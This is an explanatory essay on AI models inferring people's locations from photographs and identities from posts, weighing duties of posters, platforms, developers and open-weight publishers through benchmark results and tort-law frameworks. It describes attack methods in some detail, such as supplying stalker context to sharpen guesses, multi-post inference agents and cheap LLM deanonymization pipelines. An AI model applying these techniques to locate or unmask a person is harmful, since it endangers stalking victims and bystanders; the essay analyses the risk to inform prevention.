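# Who should prevent AI from exposing people's locations: users, platforms, model developers or open-weight publishers

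## Which parties stand between a photograph and an exposed address?

Geolocation means working out where someone took a photograph. It used to take local knowledge and patience. The AI models behind chatbots now do it for anyone who uploads a picture and asks, accurately enough to lead a stranger to someone's home. In the spring of 2025 it became a pastime. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes how people gave ChatGPT pictures of dark bars and unremarkable street corners and often got the right location quickly.

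An address obtained this way can cause inference-based harm, which is harm done with a fact that a model deduced from material that did not state it. Two related problems need different remedies. The first is that a model may leak personal data it memorised in training. Most privacy research on language models has dealt with this problem, but *Position* treats using models to deduce facts about bystanders as a fundamentally different threat. The second is that a chatbot may look an address up. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, has written about chatbots that give strangers a home address, or tell them how to find one, with the help of data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal records. Deleting the record would help in that case, but there is no record to delete when the only trace of an address is a line of roofs in a picture.

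Several people and companies handle a photograph before someone gets an address from it, and each could in principle prevent the harm. Who should be required to do so depends largely on who can do it most easily and reliably, which depends on what each of them can see.

### Three routes from a picture to a place

The oldest way a photograph can expose an address is through its metadata, the data stored in a file beside its content. Much of a photograph's metadata follows EXIF, a standard dating from 1995, whose fields can hold GPS coordinates. According to Apple's *Manage location metadata in Photos*, if the camera app has permission to use location, an iPhone uses signals from mobile networks, Wi-Fi, GPS and Bluetooth to work out its position, then writes it into every photo and video so that the owner can later search the library by place. People who receive the file may also be able to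 read the location.

Removing the coordinates is harder than one might expect. Common image formats keep metadata in the same file as the picture, so an app has to alter and rewrite the file to remove it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Stop your photos revealing your location* (2026). The location may also be stored twice, in EXIF and in a second format such as XMP. Some images online still contain their coordinates. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of AI agents that build profiles of people, found seven images with EXIF data that exposed the creator, camera model and location.

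Reading a location from an EXIF field requires no inference, since the file contains the coordinates. It matters here because deleting the coordinates blocks this route but not the other two.

The visible content of a single image can reveal where it was taken. *Mission: Impossible* (2025) names street signs, architectural styles and landmarks as typical clues, and notes that a person needs no technical expertise to have a model extract them. According to Privacy International's report *Nowhere to Hide?*, most people don't know that widely available tools can locate a photograph even after its GPS data is gone. Indoor photographs can also be traced. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, described Raven, until recently called GeoSpy, which police can use to match one photograph of a room to a particular house. It appears to draw on property sites such as Zillow and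 Airbnb.

The last route needs many posts. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who shares a screenshot of a late delivery that includes a small part of a map, then a favourite snack shop, then a station on the way home. Each post reveals little, but together they can narrow a home down to a small area. The observer in this scenario has only public posts and ordinary tools such as web search, map search and software that reads text in images.

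Peng and colleagues also built Argus, a program that automates the work. It skims all of a person's posts and forms guesses, such as which neighbourhood a restaurant suggests. It then chooses a tool to check one guess at a time, and accepts, shelves or drops each one. Accepted guesses become evidence for later ones. The team tested Argus on 50 fictional users they had written, and 63.4% of the private facts these users leaked could be inferred only by combining several posts. That share reflects the test's design, which drew on patterns from 318 real accounts, and doesn't estimate how often real people leak private facts. Still, it shows why checking each post by itself can miss the problem.

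The posts can be on different sites. In an example from *Profiling for Pennies*, an adversary combines the victim's workplace from LinkedIn with public gym check-ins from a sports app. Many people make this easier by using the same nickname everywhere.

### How a vision-language model ties a view to a place

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a typical design, one component cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model then processes those numbers together with the typed question and writes its answer a fragment at a time.

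The model learns to connect views with places through training, not from a built-in map. Developers train it on vast numbers of pictures with accompanying text, such as captions, travel pages, news reports and property listings. Certain sights often appear with certain place names, and the model's parameters come to reflect those associations. A yellow line down the middle of the road suggests North America rather than most of Europe. The script on a shop sign, the pitch of the roofs and the shape of a kerb each shift the odds further. Five or six such clues in one photograph may be enough to identify the location, though one rarely is.

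Earlier geolocation systems had to be built for that purpose. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes two older methods. Engineers either compared a photograph with a large database of pictures of known location and took the nearest match, or divided the Earth into cells and trained a program to choose one. In vision-language models the ability emerged without any training for the task, so a developer has no separate geolocation component to remove. The associations that let a model locate a balcony probably also help it caption a holiday picture or explain a foreign sign.

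Tools make models even better at working out where a photograph was taken. *GEO-Detective* (2025) combined a model with image search and software that cuts a picture into parts, to imitate how a person would approach the task. This suggests that some of the risk comes from how people use a model and what they connect to it, so an assessment of the model alone can miss that risk.

### A sunset from a balcony

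Suppose a woman has left her partner and moved to a new flat. She photographs the sunset from her balcony and posts it. Her camera has no permission to use location, so the file contains no coordinates, and she adds no place name to the post. The photo shows a railing, some roofs, a tower and a line of hills.

She is the first person who could intervene, by keeping the picture to herself, cropping it or choosing another view. Only she can be counted on to know that this is her home, that a particular man may be looking for her, and that it would be dangerous if he found her. But she probably does not know how much a model can infer about a location from a tower and a line of hills.

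The platform has the picture next. It can remove metadata, warn her before she posts or limit who sees the picture. It holds her earlier posts, the network address she uploads from and a list of any accounts she has blocked. It may make some of this public. For example, the public clues that Peng and colleagues consider include the region a platform displays based on a user's network address. Once somebody saves the picture, though, the platform can't see what happens to it.

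The former partner saves the photograph and asks a chatbot where it was taken. He can add what he remembers about her, such as that she always wanted to live near her sister, works in a hospital and cannot stand the cold. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes GeoMiner, a simulated attack in which the adversary improves the model's guess by supplying this kind of context. The former partner may therefore get a better result than a stranger would with the same photograph.

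The chatbot or app he uses may come from a different firm than the model inside it. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry's trade association, describes the usual arrangement, in which one company develops a model, a second integrates it into a product and a third uses the product. The second company writes the product's standing instructions, decides whether to attach a map search and can see an account's history. It also knows what the product is for, which the model's developer might struggle to tell from the requests alone, since a travel guide and a service for tracing people could run on the same model. Some firms in this position choose their customers one by one. Graylark Technologies, the maker of Raven, has sold access to the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, as Cox reports.

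Behind the product stands the developer, the company that trained the model and, in the case of a closed model, also runs it. Its systems receive both the picture and the question. They can refuse, or answer with a city instead of a street. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, take up exactly this position, that of a provider whose customers include people asking about others. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. The same question about a private house and a public landmark then calls for different answers. They use three levels:

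- no location, or nothing finer than a region larger than a country;
- a country or a city;
- a named site, an address or coordinates.

A model that gives more precision than people judge fitting for the image over-discloses, and one that gives less under-discloses.

The balcony picture fits this scheme badly. The tower may be a landmark that any guidebook would name, but the photo was taken from somebody's home. An innocent answer about the tower and the hills gives the former partner a bearing, which he can use with a map to find the home. OpenAI had said that it trained its models to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information". The journalist Kelsey Piper replied, as quoted in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025), that a stalker could get everything necessary from a photo without the model sharing any such information. The developer also does not know that the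 man is her former partner, and he is unlikely to say so.

If the developer's model refuses, he can try an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, run privately and alter. Grainge and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service, and from fully open-source ones, whose makers also release the training code and document the data. For the woman, the important difference is whose computer runs the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes the general point that how a company releases a model determines how much control each party has over it. The publisher of an open-weight model can test it, choose its training data and attach conditions before release. After release, the publisher doesn't see the photograph or the question when the man runs his own copy.

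Someone who wants to run an open-weight model usually downloads it from a site that hosts model weights. The people who run the site can read a model's description, see who uploaded it and count the downloads. They could take down a version advertised for tracking people, but they cannot watch what a downloader does at home. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) would spread responsibility for open models across the original providers, the "adapters" who retrain them, the hosting services and the application developers. Debate usually centres on the providers. Partnership on AI considers the others overlooked, although they help people find and use models and could also reduce harm.

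The last party is the man asking. He knows who she is, why he is asking and what he intends to do with the answer. He could prevent the harm by not asking, but he is the only party who wants the address.

### Two "end users" and a bystander

Proposals to leave the matter to "users" are ambiguous because the balcony story has two users with opposed interests, the woman who uses the platform and the man who uses the model. Advice about careful posting is meant for her, while terms of service that forbid stalking are meant for him. This section calls her the poster and him the searcher, and uses a separate term, the subject, for the person the material exposes.

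Here the woman who posts the photograph is also its subject. Suppose instead that she never posts anything, but a friend who comes to dinner photographs her at the railing and shares the picture. The friend's decision puts her at risk. She may have no account on the platform and may never have opened a chatbot, so she has no settings to change on either service. If she hears of the post, she can ask the friend to delete it, but that may be too late. *Profiling for Pennies* notes that web archives and mirrored pages often preserve earlier versions.

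### Why a total ban would be costly

If every model refused to answer questions about where a picture was taken, the former partner would find it harder to get the address, but the refusals would also hinder many people with good reasons to ask. Grainge and colleagues mention disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. OpenAI named accessibility, research and emergency response in its 2025 statement. Privacy International, whose report is mainly about the dangers, accepts that the technique may help robotics and investigative journalism.

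Journalists took an early interest in using chatbots to locate photographs. The Global Investigative Journalism Network tested two now-obsolete chatbots, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, on a photograph from Edmonton, Canada. Bing named the pyramid-roofed city hall after extra prompting. Bard could not help until the testers told it the city, and then it listed landmarks to compare with the picture. A better tool could help a reporter check whether a video of an attack shows the town it is supposed to show. It could also help a rescuer who has only a picture of a flooded street from someone who cannot say where they are, or a traveller who wants to find the beach in an old family photo.

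These people word their requests much as the former partner does. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* objects to blanket restrictions because they fail to distinguish valid uses from malicious ones. It proposes that the model judge from the image how much to disclose. This would still help the traveller, whose photograph shows a public beach, and it would often protect the woman. It would help the rescuer less, because a person trapped at home sends a picture of a home. A photograph of a bedroom might help police find an abducted child or help a violent man find his former partner, and the model could not tell from the image alone which use was intended.

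## How much can current models infer, and how much harm has followed?

Professional players of the game GeoGuessr provide a standard for judging geolocation skill. The game places a player somewhere in Google Street View, and the player guesses the location on a map. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into an offline test for 23 vision-language models. A model could turn the camera, zoom in and move along the road to the next panorama, and it had to give its coordinates after at most 40 steps. It could not search the web or open a map, and the views had no street labels.

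Forty-two of the starting points came from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups, so the finalists' guesses are on record. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4352 points out of 5000, while the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4770. The comparison is rough. Taking the better guess raises the human average, and the humans had the advantage of pointing at a map, while the models had to write down a latitude and longitude. But the humans had only one minute per round.

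GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, so Mao and colleagues used a version that players and earlier researchers had worked out:

score = 5000 × exp(−10d / D)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true place, and D, about 14,917 km, is the diagonal of the world map. A perfect guess earns 5000 points, and each additional 100 km of error lowers the remaining score by about 6.5%. An average score of 4352 corresponds to an error of 207 km, and 4770 to 70 km.

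The scoring rule deducts few points for small errors. A guess that misses by 1 km earns 4997 points and one that misses by 25 km earns 4917. That difference hardly matters to a GeoGuessr player, but for the woman on the balcony it separates her neighbourhood from her whole metropolitan area. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the world's roads, plants and buildings very well, but it is weak evidence that the model could find a flat. In another part of the test, where models had to name the location, the five strongest named the right country in 82% to 89% of cases but the right street in only 27% to 45%. Only 11 questions asked for a street.

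The scores probably understate how well the models can infer locations. Almost half of all attempts on the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because a model used up its steps or declined to guess. When Mao and colleagues took away the ability to move along the road, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose to 4646 points. The 23 models also do not include newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4.

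### Why the kind of picture matters so much

Studies that measure how often a model guesses within 1 km of the true location are more relevant to stalking. Grainge and colleagues asked 25 models for the coordinates of pictures from four sets. GPT-4.1, the most accurate, came within 1 km on 61% of pictures chosen to resemble social media posts. It came within 100 km on only 11.6% of street views from around the world, even though that target is 10,000 times larger in area. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of picture still needs explaining.

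Text is probably the main reason. About 85% of the social-media-like pictures contained some, such as a shop sign or a menu. The Earth's land has the area of roughly 47 million circles with a radius of 1 km. Vegetation and climate that rule out 98% of the land still leave nearly a million of them, whereas the name of a restaurant with a single branch leaves only one. People tend to photograph each other in places that have names, while a random stretch of road often offers only clues like vegetation and climate.

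Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Not Where You Think*, using 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, 150 of them of residential scenes. They excluded famous landmarks and anything else that directly gave away the location. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search and a set of structured prompts, placed 25.7% of the photographs within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. Its median error was 9 km, but a few very large errors raised the mean to 521 km.

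The team then looked at which clues the model had listed. Signs were among them in 69% of the cases it placed within 1 km, and small street furniture and fittings in 66%. Where the model got only the broad region right, the listed clues were the type of environment, the plants and the climate. These lists may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they fit the pattern that Grainge and colleagues found.

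One example closely resembles the balcony story. A photograph looking out over a shopping street showed the signs of a cosmetics chain, a jeweller and a bowling restaurant. None of these businesses is rare, but the model worked out that all three share one development in Austin, Texas. It then guessed which apartment building the picture was taken from, and which side of the building.

In a city with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, about 15,700 people live within 1 km of a given point, so a guess that accurate does not identify an address. None of these tests measures how often a model finds the exact address, so the percentages are not rates of exposed homes. But the former partner can use a map and the photograph to narrow a rough answer down to an address, so an answer that would be useless to a burglar with no particular target could be enough for him.

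### General chatbots and specialised programs

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the tests behind earlier published rankings, which had suggested that the greatest danger came from programs built specially for geolocation. These programs rely on reference collections of photographs with known coordinates. In four of the five standard test collections the paper checked, between 56% and 98% of the pictures came from accounts that had also supplied pictures to the reference data. A program could therefore do well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits and then guessing one of that photographer's usual places.

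To measure the effect, the team rebuilt the reference data for two collections so that no photographer had pictures in both the reference and test data. They also made control versions of the same size by removing pictures at random. On a collection of street-level images, removing the shared photographers' pictures lowered the accuracy of three specialised methods at naming the country by 27 to 39 percentage points. Random removal changed their accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so having less data cannot explain the drop.

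Before the change, the specialised program PLONK led on the street-level images with 74%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 66%. Afterwards PLONK fell to 47%, while Gemini, which did not use the reference data, kept the same score and came first. GPT-6.1 Sol came second. The same two models took the top places on a collection of Flickr photographs. Their developers do not disclose the training data, which may well include some of the same public pictures, so the general models' scores could also be affected by a leak. Even so, the result shifts attention from specialist software to chatbots that anyone can use.

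The flaw also points to a risk for people who post a lot. For 568 of the Flickr photographs, a simple matching program found its closest match among other pictures from the same account, and it placed 78% of these within 1 km. When Jiang and colleagues made it use the best match from a different account, the figure fell to 5%. A searcher could use the same kind of matching, so someone who left coordinates on their old photographs may have made their new ones easier to place.

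| Pictures | Model | Placed within 1 km | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling social media posts, mostly with text | GPT-4.1 | 61% | Grainge and colleagues |
| Ordinary outdoor scenes, no landmarks | Gemini 3 Flash with web search and structured prompts | 26% | Shi and colleagues |
| Flickr photographs (YFCC4k collection) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Flickr photographs (Im2GPS3k collection) | GPT-4.1 | 19% | Grainge and colleagues |

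The rows reflect different methods and different pictures, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, the oldest model has both the highest and the lowest figure, which suggests that the picture's content matters at least as much as the choice of model.

### What web search and other tools add

Tools help most when a picture contains something to look up. Shi and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-5 mini on their 525 photographs. When asked directly, the model placed 7.6% of them within 1 km of the true location. With web search, it placed 11.1% within 1 km but slightly fewer within 25 km.

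The team's own method, GeoTrace, reached 17.0%. It makes the model list its clues before guessing. The model then chooses a country, a state or province, a city, a neighbourhood and finally a street, checking each choice against the web before making the next. This costs less than 20 cents a picture and needs no expertise beyond the prompts. A careful searcher can therefore get more than twice as many street-level hits as a careless one using the same cheap model.

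Web search does not always help models infer locations. When Mao and colleagues gave it to 13 models, seven improved their scores on the championship rounds and only four did on a second set of locations. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, largely because it declined to guess less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 championship rounds, which the researchers attribute to models using their steps to search instead of answer.

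*GEO-Detective* shows a similar effect for reverse image search, which finds pictures that resemble the one submitted. OpenAI's o3 named the right country for 35.5% of pictures rated difficult, and for 40.1% once it had reverse image search and other tools. The share it left unanswered fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. By subtraction, its wrong answers roughly doubled, from 19% to 37%. The tools added more wrong answers than right ones, which is a risk to whoever lives at an address the model wrongly identifies.

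### Identifying people from what they write

Anonymous posts can indirectly reveal where someone lives, because once a searcher has the name behind the account, data brokers can often supply the address. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. The 2026 experiments go further and test whether models can identify the writer.

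Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, report precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the people it could have found that it identified correctly. A system can raise its precision by answering only when its confidence is high, but this lowers its recall.

Their first experiment used 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and account handles, summarized each person's posts, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people and got 25 wrong, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

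The second experiment worked in the opposite direction, as a stalker who knows the victim's name would. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, it searched for the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model condensed each user's posts into a short biography. Software converted the biographies into lists of numbers and picked the 100 closest to each LinkedIn profile. A second model chose the most likely match or none, and a third checked the choice and assigned it a confidence level. At 99% precision, the system found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

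People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page were not trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that such accounts are easier to identify than most. They argue that this inflates recall but not precision, since a cautious system should not make more wrong guesses about strangers. The claim about precision is less certain than it sounds, because precision also depends on how many of the people searched for have an account in the pool.

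The team tested this on Reddit users and estimated that, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, the system would find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That requires it to produce a false match less than once in a million searches for people who are not there. The team ran 5,000 such searches. Even if none produced a false match, the true error rate could be several in 10,000, and at that rate nearly every match would be false. The method clearly works when the pool probably contains the target, but its reliability when most searches have no match is an extrapolation.

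The experiment closest to real conditions was also the smallest. The system tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not be certain. People who share more are much easier to identify. In a test that matched Reddit users' two sets of posts by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users with one film in common between the sets and 48% for those with ten or more.

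In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. One co-author had helped run ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2020 and still had its 15,136 anonymous peer reviews. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

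The models recognise people whose writing appeared in their training data. Desai and colleagues had the models rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the writer of 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by users who had not posted there in that time. When it claimed at least 25% confidence on the public texts, it was right 87% of the time, which helps a searcher judge which answers to believe.

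Being recognised by writing style is hardly a threat yet to someone who has published little, such as the woman on the balcony. The method of Lermen and colleagues is a greater threat to her, because it uses the facts in a person's posts and doesn't require a model to have seen their writing before. If the two methods were combined, a model could link an anonymous post to a username by its style, and a search through that user's other posts could then reveal their name.

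There is some disagreement about whether models do anything here that people could not. Lermen and colleagues think that models mostly pick up signals a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is the lower cost. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) points to a difference in ability as well. In its test, human researchers named the right author of an anonymised paper 11% of the time, and language models did so 42% of the time under the same conditions. This doesn't refute the argument about cost, because a detective with a week to spend might do better than the researchers did. The distinction may not matter much to a victim, since an attack that used to require a paid investigator now costs a few dollars either way.

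### Incidents, warnings and what lies between

All of these results come from researchers' tests of models on pictures and texts with known answers. Harm requires somebody to act on an answer, and none of the studies measured how many people were harmed. Shi and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that 2.7 million residents aged 16 or older were stalked with technology in 2019. That figure suggests how many people have reason to fear being found, but it covers technology in general and predates chatbots that could interpret photographs, so it doesn't measure how many people a model has helped to find.

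Real incidents in which a photograph revealed someone's location are easier to find than incidents in which an AI model inferred it. Shi and colleagues also mention a widely reported stalking case in Japan in 2019, in which the man used the reflection in a woman's pupil in a selfie to find her, without an AI model. *GEO-Detective* states that the news has often reported similar incidents and cites two articles. One is about the fugitive software entrepreneur John McAfee, whose location leaked in 2012 through a photograph's metadata, again without inference by an AI model.

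Two reports from 2026 are closer to the subject, but neither shows that AI helped a stalker find someone. Komando (2026), in *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met*, described two arrests within two weeks, in two US states, of men accused of stalking women they had never met. Each man had seen the woman on social media and tracked her down. A chatbot could have helped with that, but so could a tagged workplace or an ordinary name search. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, warned that such prompts could help stalkers spy on their victims.

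The case with the clearest link to a chatbot was a prosecution in Palm Beach County, Florida, covered in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news item that relays reporting by *USA Today*, gives the details. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges and received eight years' probation. He knew the woman well and described to the chatbot the places she often went, and nothing in the account suggests that he needed a model to find her.

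That case also shows why there would be little public evidence even if models were causing real harm. According to IT之家, the file that the police reviewed contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so it would not have shown whether the chatbot told him where she was. In most cases there would be no file. A woman who finds her former partner outside her new building seldom learns how he found her, and he has no reason to tell her. A news report of a burglary is even less likely to mention how the burglar chose the house.

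The shortage of known cases is weak evidence about how much harm has occurred. Suppose an inferred location played a part in one in every thousand cases of stalking with technology. At the 2019 level, that would mean 2,700 victims a year in the United States alone, yet it could easily produce only a handful of news stories, or none. A far smaller number of victims could also produce the same coverage. The evidence therefore doesn't support claims that models have caused a wave of stalking or that the danger is imaginary.

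The added harm will probably fall unevenly. Many stalkers are former partners who already have the address, so a model gives them nothing new. The added risk is greater for people who have moved away from someone dangerous, people a stranger has noticed online, and people who write under a pseudonym because they have something to fear. These groups may be small relative to everyone who posts photographs, but they have the most to lose, and an average over all users would hide the harm to them.

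Police could collect better evidence by recording how offenders found their victims, and domestic-violence charities could ask the people they help. The companies that run closed models are in the best position to count attempts, and the Florida case shows that OpenAI reviews conversations when it suspects that a user plans to hurt someone. These companies could publish how often people ask where a private home is, although that count would not show how many requests led to someone turning up at the home.

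## How does one decide which party should bear a duty?

Lawmakers may have to assign duties before anyone knows how much harm location inference causes. Until they do, the loss stays with the person whose home somebody found. Economists and lawyers have studied how to assign such duties since the 1960s, mainly for accidents, pollution and quarrels between neighbours. Their basic method is to compare what a party would have to spend or give up on a precaution with the harm the precaution would prevent. This method works fairly well for photographs, but it needs adjusting for deliberate harms.

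### Why the parties can't settle it by agreement

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that such conflicts are reciprocal. In one of his examples, noise from a confectioner's machinery disrupted a doctor's work. Silencing the machinery would have helped the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so the problem was to avoid the more serious harm. In the balcony story, answering the former partner's question endangers the woman, while banning all such answers hurts the traveller and the rescuer. These harms aren't necessarily equal, but weighing a restriction means counting the harm it would cause as well as the harm it would prevent.

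Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the best arrangement whichever of them the law held liable. Suppose a field makes a farmer a $2 profit each year, and a neighbour's growing herd would destroy $3 worth of its crop. If the neighbour has to pay for damage, he will offer the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted, and both will gain. If he doesn't have to pay, planting would lose the farmer $1, so the field stays unplanted anyway, and the law affects only who bears the loss.

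Real bargains do have costs, which Coase attributes to the steps of finding the other party, making an offer, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. The woman on the balcony would fail at the first step, because she doesn't know which model her former partner will use. She would need an agreement with every developer, since he could still get the answer from the model of any that refused. She would also have to tell each developer where she lives so that it could protect her home, which would create a record of what she wants to hide. She could not check whether the developers kept their promises, because other people ask the questions in private.

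Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, make the same argument about AI in general. Bargaining over risk fails when it is expensive or when the parties know very different amounts about the system, and some victims have no contract with any of the companies involved. A woman who appears in a photograph posted by a friend has no such contract. The friend has one with the platform, but can only accept its terms or leave.

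So the law's first decision tends to last. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, call this decision an entitlement, because the state must say whose interest prevails when two conflict. The state must also choose how to protect that interest. Under a property rule, a developer would need the woman's consent before its model could locate her home, and getting consent from everyone with a balcony would run into all the obstacles Coase describes. Under a liability rule, the developer could go ahead but would have to pay damages set by a court. Legislators can instead prescribe precautions directly. Coase thought economists tended to overrate regulation, but he allowed that it might do better than bargaining when a harm affects many people.

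### The least-cost avoider

Calabresi (1970) argued in *The costs of accidents* that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, as far as fairness allows. This leads to the idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest total cost, including costs other than money. When a developer makes its model refuse requests, the engineers' time is probably a small part of the cost, and the larger part is the value of the answers that honest people no longer get.

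Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, set out Calabresi's three kinds of cost: the harm plus the effort of avoiding it, the cost of spreading losses, and the cost of running the system. The last could be decisive for photographs, because a rule that made a court study the roofs and hills in each picture might cost more than it saved. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, objects to the second category because compensation only moves money from one person to another. A calculation like the one below therefore counts the injury once, whoever pays for it.

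Often nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that the cost should then go to the party that can most easily correct an error in placing it, by inducing the least-cost avoider to act. This favours duties on companies. If posters turned out to be the least-cost avoiders, a platform could change a default setting or show a warning to all of them at once, whereas no single poster could make a platform act.

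Posner mainly criticizes Calabresi's use of evidence. Calabresi condemned the existing law of negligence without examining how it worked in practice, and claimed that compensation schemes for injured workers had greatly reduced accidents. Posner replies that the effect was unclear, and that the schemes may even have made workers less careful. The same criticism applies to anyone who names the least-cost avoider of location exposure without evidence.

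### The Hand formula

A test for whether a party should take a particular precaution comes from a dispute about a sunken barge. The Anna C, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944 after men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had been aboard to notice the leak.

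The judge, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

It was fair to require an attendant aboard during working hours in a crowded harbour, and the barge had none, so its owner could recover only two thirds of the losses from the sinking.

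Hand applied the formula here to a victim's care of its own property, although it is usually quoted against people who injure others. It can therefore apply to what posters and subjects do. Hand also took a broad view of the burden. The attendant had to be free to go ashore at times, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". A rule that the woman never photograph anything from her own home would similarly restrict her freedom, which is a much greater burden than the time it takes to crop a picture.

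As written, the formula fits a precaution that removes the whole risk. Most only reduce it, so the right comparison is between the burden and the reduction in expected harm:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, states the general version. If a party spends x on care, the probability of harm is p(x) and the harm is h, then society should want the x that makes x + p(x)h as small as possible. Spending should rise until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A platform might therefore be right to remove coordinates from every file and also right not to have a person inspect every picture.

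### When two parties can each reduce the harm

Shavell points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident completely on its own, in which case it would be wasteful for both to act. But neither cropping a photograph nor making a model more cautious is certain to keep an address hidden, and each can reduce the risk that the other leaves. The quantity to minimise is then x + y + p(x, y)h, where y is what the victim spends on care, and the best solution may have both parties taking some care.

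A rule that makes one party take care can lead the other to take less. In Shavell's model, victims who always receive full compensation take no care. The traditional remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which victims who took too little care lose their claim. The law can also hold companies liable only if they fall below a required standard. Companies then meet the standard to avoid paying, and victims take care because they bear any loss that still occurs.

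The worry that compensation makes victims careless applies less to stalking than to dented cars, because money can repair a car but can't restore a woman's safety once a violent man knows her address. She would have strong reasons to be careful under any rule. A defence of contributory negligence would add little to those reasons and could greatly reduce her compensation.

Companies raise a different problem, which Shavell calls the level of activity. A developer that meets the required standard of care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding how widely to let users ask questions about images or whether to attach a map search. Making the developer pay for all the harm would correct this, but victims who are compensated would have less reason to limit what they post. Shavell shows that no rule based only on how careful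 each side was can lead both sides to the right level of care and the right level of activity, so lawmakers have to decide whose activity matters more.

### What makes a party reliable

A precaution's low cost matters little if the party responsible for it is unlikely to take it, or if it fails against the people it is meant to stop. Four factors seem to matter most in deciding who should bear a duty.

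One factor is what each party knows about the risk. Neither the woman nor the developer can carry out Hand's calculation alone. She can't judge the probability of harm (P), and the developer can't judge the size of the loss (L) because it doesn't know that she exists. A duty on her would work better if somebody told her what models can infer. A duty on the developer has to rely on averages, or on signs that a picture shows a private home.

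The party must also have control at the right moment. Hand accepted that the attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men on the tug would have ignored his protests. But the attendant's absence mattered because he could have called for help once the barge was leaking. With photographs, the company that runs a closed model may get its chance to act years after the poster and the platform had theirs, when the poster has already deleted the post.

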